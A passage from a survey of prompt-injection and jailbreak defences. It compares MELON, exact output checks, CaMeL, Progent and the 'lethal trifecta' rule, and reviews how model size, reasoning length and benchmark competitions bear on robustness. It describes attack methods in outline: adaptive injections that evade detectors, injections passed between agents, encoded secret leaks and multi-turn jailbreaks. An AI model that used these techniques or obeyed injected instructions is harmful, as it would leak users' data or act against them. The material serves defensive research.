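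MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with a neutral task in place of the user's request. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably comes from an instruction in the data, and MELON stops the agent.

Each test assumes that an injection affects the test run in the same way as the real one. Because the detector and the agent have different instructions, an attacker can write text that diverts the agent but still lets the detector repeat its word. Against MELON, the attacker can make the injected instruction depend on the user's request, so that the harmful call is missing from the second run. Nasr and colleagues broke both defences, and MELON failed more often when the attacking model knew how MELON worked. A test that works only while it stays secret offers weak protection, because attackers can study a product for months.

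### Exact checks for known secrets

A filter doesn't have to judge meaning if the developer knows exactly which text must not get out. Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared nine configurations on such a task in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They put three secrets, including an access token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of Gemini played a user trying to extract them. In each of up to 500 rounds, it wrote ten attacks, saw the replies and developed the most promising attacks further.

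A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's hidden name and 0.05 for each longer phrase copied from the system prompt. The table shows how many rounds it took to reach a score of at least 0.9.

| Defence | Rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input filter (fixed patterns and a language model) | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
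| Stated ranking of system and user text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All of these together | Not within 500 |
| Output check | Not within 500 |
| All of these together, with the output check | Not within 500 |

The output check is a few lines of ordinary code that block any reply containing a passage from the system prompt. Only the two configurations with this check leaked nothing. With the other defences combined but no output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. None of them revealed a secret, because the highest score was 0.10 and revealing a single secret would have scored 0.30.

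Exact checking suits this task because there are only three secrets and the developer knows them all. A random token almost never appears in a reply by chance, so searching for it causes hardly any false alarms, and a text search flags every exact match, however persuasive the prompt. Filtering inputs is much harder because users can ask for a secret in endless ways. Harmful answers are also hard to check exactly, since nobody can list every way of explaining how to make a weapon.

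The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the score and the check both search for exact copies. If the model spells out a secret letter by letter or encodes it in Base64, the reply passes the check and also counts as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such leaks. Rando and colleagues had warned of the same circularity in defences that use the evaluator's own judge as their filter. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks without a leak, but they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. Swept AI, the company behind the study, also sells security testing.

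They also advise keeping the token in separate software and having the model only call a tool that uses it, so the model has no secret to reveal.

### CaMeL step by step

Software can also check an agent's actions without judging the text that led to them. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed using two language models, an arrangement that *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's results in variables, which the privileged model can pass on by name without seeing their contents.

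CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds checks on the data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model sees only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that gets the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
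2. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and keeps it in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and asks for Bob's address. The answer has to have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its origin. Because the address came from an email that anyone could have written, it counts as untrusted. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, and they can also record who may read a value.
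5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks a rule that allows messages only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, it asks the user for approval.

An instruction in the email to delete the user's files would fail, because the program has no step that deletes files and nothing in the email can add one. A parameterised query protects a database in the same way. An injection could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. With two models alone, the reminder would then go to the attacker. CaMeL's tags and rules are designed to prevent this.

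On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). No injection of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used 2.7 to 2.8 times as many input and output tokens as the undefended agent.

### CaMeL with several agents

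The loss of usefulness can be much larger on other tasks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where one agent distributes professional tasks among four specialised ones. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output before deciding how to use it, but a CaMeL agent has to write the whole program before it sees any output. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

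The researchers also tested security on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The average attack success rate over the five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL. Almost all of the drop came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 was already at 0% without CaMeL, which they attribute to the benchmark's fixed attacks and not to immunity.

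Every attack that still succeeded used the same gap. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague called Julie. The first agent gets the data from a database, where someone has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL correctly treats this text as data. But the coordinating agent then puts the summary into a message to a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent takes the message as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its plan.

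Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a system has at least two agents that pass on messages freely, and any tool returns untrusted data, then some user request leads to a plan that depends on that data. They propose giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains a tool's output. This stopped all the attacks in the test but lowered the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points.

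### What the separation leaves open

A fixed plan doesn't guarantee correct results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a similar system called FIDES, notes that an injection can still make the quarantined model return something false. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Tags can catch this if the rules forbid sending such data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their experiments without such rules, so their results show only that injections couldn't add steps to a plan.

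Even with tags, untrusted text can influence which part of a plan runs. Suppose a program accepts an invitation if an email describes a work meeting and declines it otherwise. Whoever writes the email can choose which reply is sent, even though neither reply contains any text from the email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that track only the data don't protect every plan of this kind. CaMeL's developers also showed that their own system can leak information indirectly, for example when an attacker triggers an error that depends on private data.

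In some tasks, untrusted text has to determine what the agent does. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following the steps on a web page, nobody can write the plan before reading the page. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. Someone also has to write the security rules and keep them up to date. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about such rules.

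### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

A simpler precaution is to choose an agent's abilities so that an injection can't do much harm. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users never to combine three things in one agent:

- access to private data,
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and
- a way to send information to the outside.

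To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send data out. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction. An agent that reads web pages and private files but can't send anything out may obey an injected instruction to collect passwords, but it can't send them to the attacker. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot worked because the assistant met all three conditions.

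This rule is easy to break by accident. A tool for reading and sending email provides all three at once, because anyone can write to the user. Outside communication also includes less obvious channels, such as loading an image from a web address that contains the stolen data. Willison lists over a dozen affected products and says that their makers usually fixed the problem by closing the outside channel. But people now combine tools from different suppliers, so no single supplier can prevent a dangerous combination.

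The rule addresses only data theft. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files is dangerous even without access to private data or a way to send data out. The rule also excludes many of the most useful agents, including any assistant that answers email. Systems like CaMeL try to make these agents safe by checking each use of the data instead of removing an ability.

### An adaptive test of limits on actions

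Most of the evidence for such systems comes from fixed attacks, which had also made many filters and trained defences look effective. Narisetty and colleagues pointed this out in June 2026 and ran a first small adaptive test, on Progent rather than CaMeL. Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions and blocks any that the list doesn't allow. Its developers had reported that it lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

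Progent makes its decisions with ordinary code, but a language model writes the permissions and can extend them during a task. Narisetty and colleagues tried to get that model to permit a harmful action by writing an injection that presented the action as a necessary step the user had already approved. The agent and the permission-writing model were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The test used three of AgentDojo's four environments, with eight user tasks in each, and the researchers ran it three times.

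| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average ASR | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, which agrees with what Progent's developers found with their own attacks. But it may have been a weak attack. The researchers suspect that making the injection sound harmless to the permission model also made the agent less likely to follow it. The numbers are also small. Banking has 72 task combinations, so the increase there is from between one and two successes per run to between two and three. The office environment adds nothing to the comparison because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence.

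Narisetty and colleagues did not optimise the attack automatically, as Nasr and colleagues did, or try to reach a harmful goal using only calls that the permissions already allowed. The second approach seems the most natural way to attack a system like Progent, because its code will block a forbidden call however persuasive the text is. With the defence in place, the agent completed far fewer of the users' tasks, and the runs needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company building tools of this kind, and they describe their result as preliminary.

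### Why limits on actions don't stop jailbreaks

All of these systems trust the user's request and distrust the data. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so CaMeL's privileged model would read the harmful request directly and plan how to fulfil it. The checks would find nothing wrong because every value would have an acceptable origin.

Developers can prevent some misuse by limiting tools so that a jailbroken agent can't attack a website or place an order. But these limits don't help when the harm is in the reply, such as an explanation of how to make a weapon. To stop that reply, something has to read it and decide whether it is harmful. This leaves developers with the model's own refusals and classifiers such as Anthropic's, both of which can misjudge a text.

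Some injections raise the same difficulty. A planted instruction might make an assistant describe a bad product as excellent or leave a warning out of a summary. The assistant takes no forbidden action, and the user still receives the summary they asked for. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks from what the system protects against.

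## Do larger models and longer reasoning resist better?

Where no software check applies, safety depends on how well a model or a classifier judges text. Developers have improved models' judgement on ordinary tasks by making the models larger and letting them reason longer before they answer. Neither method needs a list of possible attacks, so both might avoid the main weakness of adversarial training, which protects less well against attacks unlike those used in training.

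### Model size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared different sizes of model within two open families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The researchers fine-tuned the models on classification tasks such as recognising spam, because even tiny models can do most of these, and then attacked them with computed suffixes. An attack counted as a success only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand.

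Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on only some tasks. On film review classification, GCG succeeded in nearly every case against the smallest Pythia model and in under 20% against the largest. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

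The chat versions of Qwen2.5 became steadily harder to jailbreak with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because they had safety training, and larger models learn more from each safety example. Without such training, larger models may even be easier to jailbreak. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* cites a study by Ren and colleagues in which models with more pre-training compute did worse on jailbreak benchmarks.

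### The cost of attack and defence

A success rate measured at one attack strength can't show how a model will fare later, because the attacker can use more compute. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, both before and after adversarial training. They therefore examined how fast each side's compute needs grow.

Each round of adversarial training used 1,000 examples, some of them modified to attack the current version of the model. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds lowered it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total because each round required more.

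Let D be the compute spent on adversarial training, and let A be the compute an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate. If the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic,

A = c · Dˢ

When the defender doubles D, the attacker has to multiply A by 2ˢ. At s = 1, the attacker also has to double A. For Pythia on the spam task, s was below 1 at every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled D would force the attacker only to double A.

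Larger models shifted the balance between attack and defence in the defender's favour across the range tested. If this trend continued, a large enough model would take more resources to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. More capable models are also more valuable targets, so attackers may be willing to devote more resources to them.

The balance is worse for the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training. After training against suffixes, large models were better than small ones at resisting an adversarial string placed nine tenths of the way through the prompt, but no model reliably resisted one placed at the start. However, Howe and colleagues computed their training attacks with GCG, and they note that continuous attacks, which need less compute, might change the slope in the defender's favour.

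### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and the computation it uses to answer is called inference-time compute. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, and varied how long the models reasoned. The team did no adversarial training for these tasks.

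Many of the tests used arithmetic. The model had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage, in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42, or add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. The results varied with the task:

| Attack | Task | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the unwanted behaviour | Arithmetic | Success fell towards zero |
| Another model rewrites the attack up to 25 times | Arithmetic, clear written rules | Success fell |
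| Instructions planted in a web page | Answering a factual question | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| 35 known jailbreaks | 60 harmful requests | Robustness rose almost steadily |
| Another model rewrites the request up to 25 times | Harmful requests | Little sign of improvement |
| Many examples, with the request in the past tense | Harmful requests | No clear improvement, with success rates up to 25% |

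More reasoning didn't always reduce attack success steadily. One attack tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer. It failed when the model did very little reasoning, probably because the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction either. With more reasoning, the attack succeeded more often at first, then less often.

Zaremba and colleagues explain the difference between tasks by what a model needs to comply with a policy. A policy has to exist, and the model has to know it, separate instructions from data, and apply the policy to the case at hand. Longer reasoning helps the model apply the policy, but it can't supply a missing rule or settle what a vague one means.

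The arithmetic tests had a complete rule and one correct answer. Harmful requests are harder to classify because much information has both harmless and harmful uses. When the attacking model removed the stated bad intention from a request, answering the new version might no longer break OpenAI's policy, but the automatic judge still counted the answer as a successful attack. The researchers therefore attribute many of these successes to a mismatch between the judge and the policy. That may be right, but it also means these tests can't show whether reasoning helps when a skilled attacker disguises a dangerous request.

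Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels without knowing which level they faced, and expert judges reviewed the results. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts per level, then tested each level against the 80 prompts collected from the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
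| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest reasoning roughly doubled the testers' work. That helps, but much less than in arithmetic, where attack success fell towards zero, and the three middle levels hardly differed. The developer also pays for longer reasoning on every harmless request, while an attacker can stop once one attempt works.

### Tests on other models

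Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A program controlled the length of the reasoning by ending it at a set number of tokens, or adding the word "Wait" if the model tried to stop earlier.

When the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of the injected instructions in the SEP dataset to ignoring about 75%. Its resistance to prompts meant to extract a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, staying at around 70% for Qwen3-8B. OpenAI found the same pattern.

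The injection result depends on an explicit rule that Wu and colleagues gave the models, which was not to follow instructions in the data. A working agent often can't have such a rule, because its user may want it to follow some of the instructions it reads.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that longer reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. On this hypothesis, reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, so adversarial training would make longer reasoning more effective.

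Two models also resisted attacks better with reasoning than without it. In a test of 15 closed models by Cisco, which sells security products, attacks spread over several messages succeeded almost 45 percentage points less often against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast when reasoning was turned on. Of a set of recorded injections, 30% succeeded against Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with reasoning and 35% without it. Neither comparison separates the effect of reasoning length from the effects of other differences between the two versions.

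### Attacks on the reasoning itself

An attacker can try to cut a model's reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues added a prompt for this purpose to 64 examples of unwanted behaviour. The prompt made o1-mini reason much less and fail more often, but had less effect on o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning as a possible sign of this attack.

More reasoning helps on average, but very long reasoning can be a bad sign. At every requested reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in a typical case. The model seemed to have got stuck in unproductive loops. An attacker might exploit this by distracting a model with a puzzle.

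A model's reasoning can also reveal forbidden content that its answer leaves out. If each reasoning token has at least a one in 10,000 chance of revealing such content, the chance that the reasoning reveals any is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000, by the same arithmetic as for repeated attacks. Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning of their open models and found forbidden content more often when the reasoning was longer. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the share of injection tests with reasoning free of such content fell from about 90% to below 20%.

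When an attack affects a model's reasoning but not its final answer, the harm depends on the attacker's aim. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the answer omits it. An injected question that the model answers only in its reasoning may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the danger for agents that call tools while they reason, because they act before giving a final answer.

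### A public competition on 13 models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, holds public competitions in which people attack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that Gray Swan designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models by writing text for a place that an outsider could control, such as an email or a code comment. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action without revealing it in its final reply.

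The researchers describe no filters around the models, and reasoning was off for all but three of the 13. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low partly because every trial message counts as an attempt, even if the participant never submitted it for judging. Attacks succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

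The attackers had advantages a stranger would usually lack, since they saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But they had to succeed within a single turn.

Capability explained little of the difference in attack success rates between models. The correlation was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within the Claude family, the more capable models had lower rates (0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

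They then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Of the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% also worked on each of the other models, whereas none of those that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Attacks that work on the most robust model can therefore often be reused on others. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

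Attackers also broke every agent in an earlier competition on Gray Swan's platform. Zou reports a rate of one violation per 25 chats, or 4%, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*. The overall rate in the later competition was 3.2%, but the models and the conditions for success were different, so the lower rate isn't evidence of progress.

### Injection results for models of 2026

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, compares several companies' models on one injection test. TechFeed describes the test as 1,130 widely applicable attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*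 (2026) quotes these results:

| Model | Developer | Broken within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. In the same table, GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than its predecessor, so a newer and more capable model isn't automatically more robust. The comparison doesn't give separate figures with and without outside safeguards. The evaluation is static, with a fixed collection of attacks, so an attack optimised against Opus 5 could succeed much more often.

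The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 depends heavily on which attacks are used. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports higher rates from another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

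Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched late in 2026 and funded by the company itself, compares models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers broke Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Open models did much worse, at 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. One can't combine these rates with those in Anthropic's table, even though both tests allow 15 attacks, because the collections of attacks may differ.

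### Jailbreaks over several messages

The evidence on jailbreaks is less reassuring. Cisco compared attacks that use a single message with attacks that continue over a conversation. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.2% of single-message attacks and 11.2% of conversation attacks succeeded. Against GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.7% and 24.7%. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher for conversation attacks than for single-message attacks. Across all 15 models, the success rate of conversation attacks ranged from 8% to 88%.

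Longer attacks don't always work better, since all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks spread over a conversation better than attacks in a single message. But safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to Gray Swan's tracker.

### The model's share of the improvement

A developer has to run the same attack with and without safeguards to measure how much protection comes from the model and how much from the safeguards. Anthropic has published such comparisons for prompt injections, and VentureBeat reports one for Claude Opus 4.8. In a coding environment, Gray Swan's adaptive automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The safeguards thus stopped about 70% of the attacks that got past the model.

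In a test of Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker kept trying. VentureBeat gives a success rate without safeguards of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards. The attack success rate in coding was 7.03% for the later Opus 4.8, but the attack may have become stronger, so the increase doesn't prove that Anthropic's models got worse.

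The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. But it reports this near-immunity in Anthropic's own software, which can add safeguards, so the result can't be credited to the model alone.

The best evidence that models themselves have improved comes from Dziemian and colleagues' replay of recorded attacks, 45% of which succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Even this comparison favours the newer model, because the collection included attacks that people had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro but none developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

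Both the model and its safeguards help resist injections, and how much each contributes depends on the setting and how persistent the attacker is. For jailbreaks about weapons, the largest measured gain comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate from the model. Longer reasoning barely changed how often the models in Wu and colleagues' study refused harmful requests.
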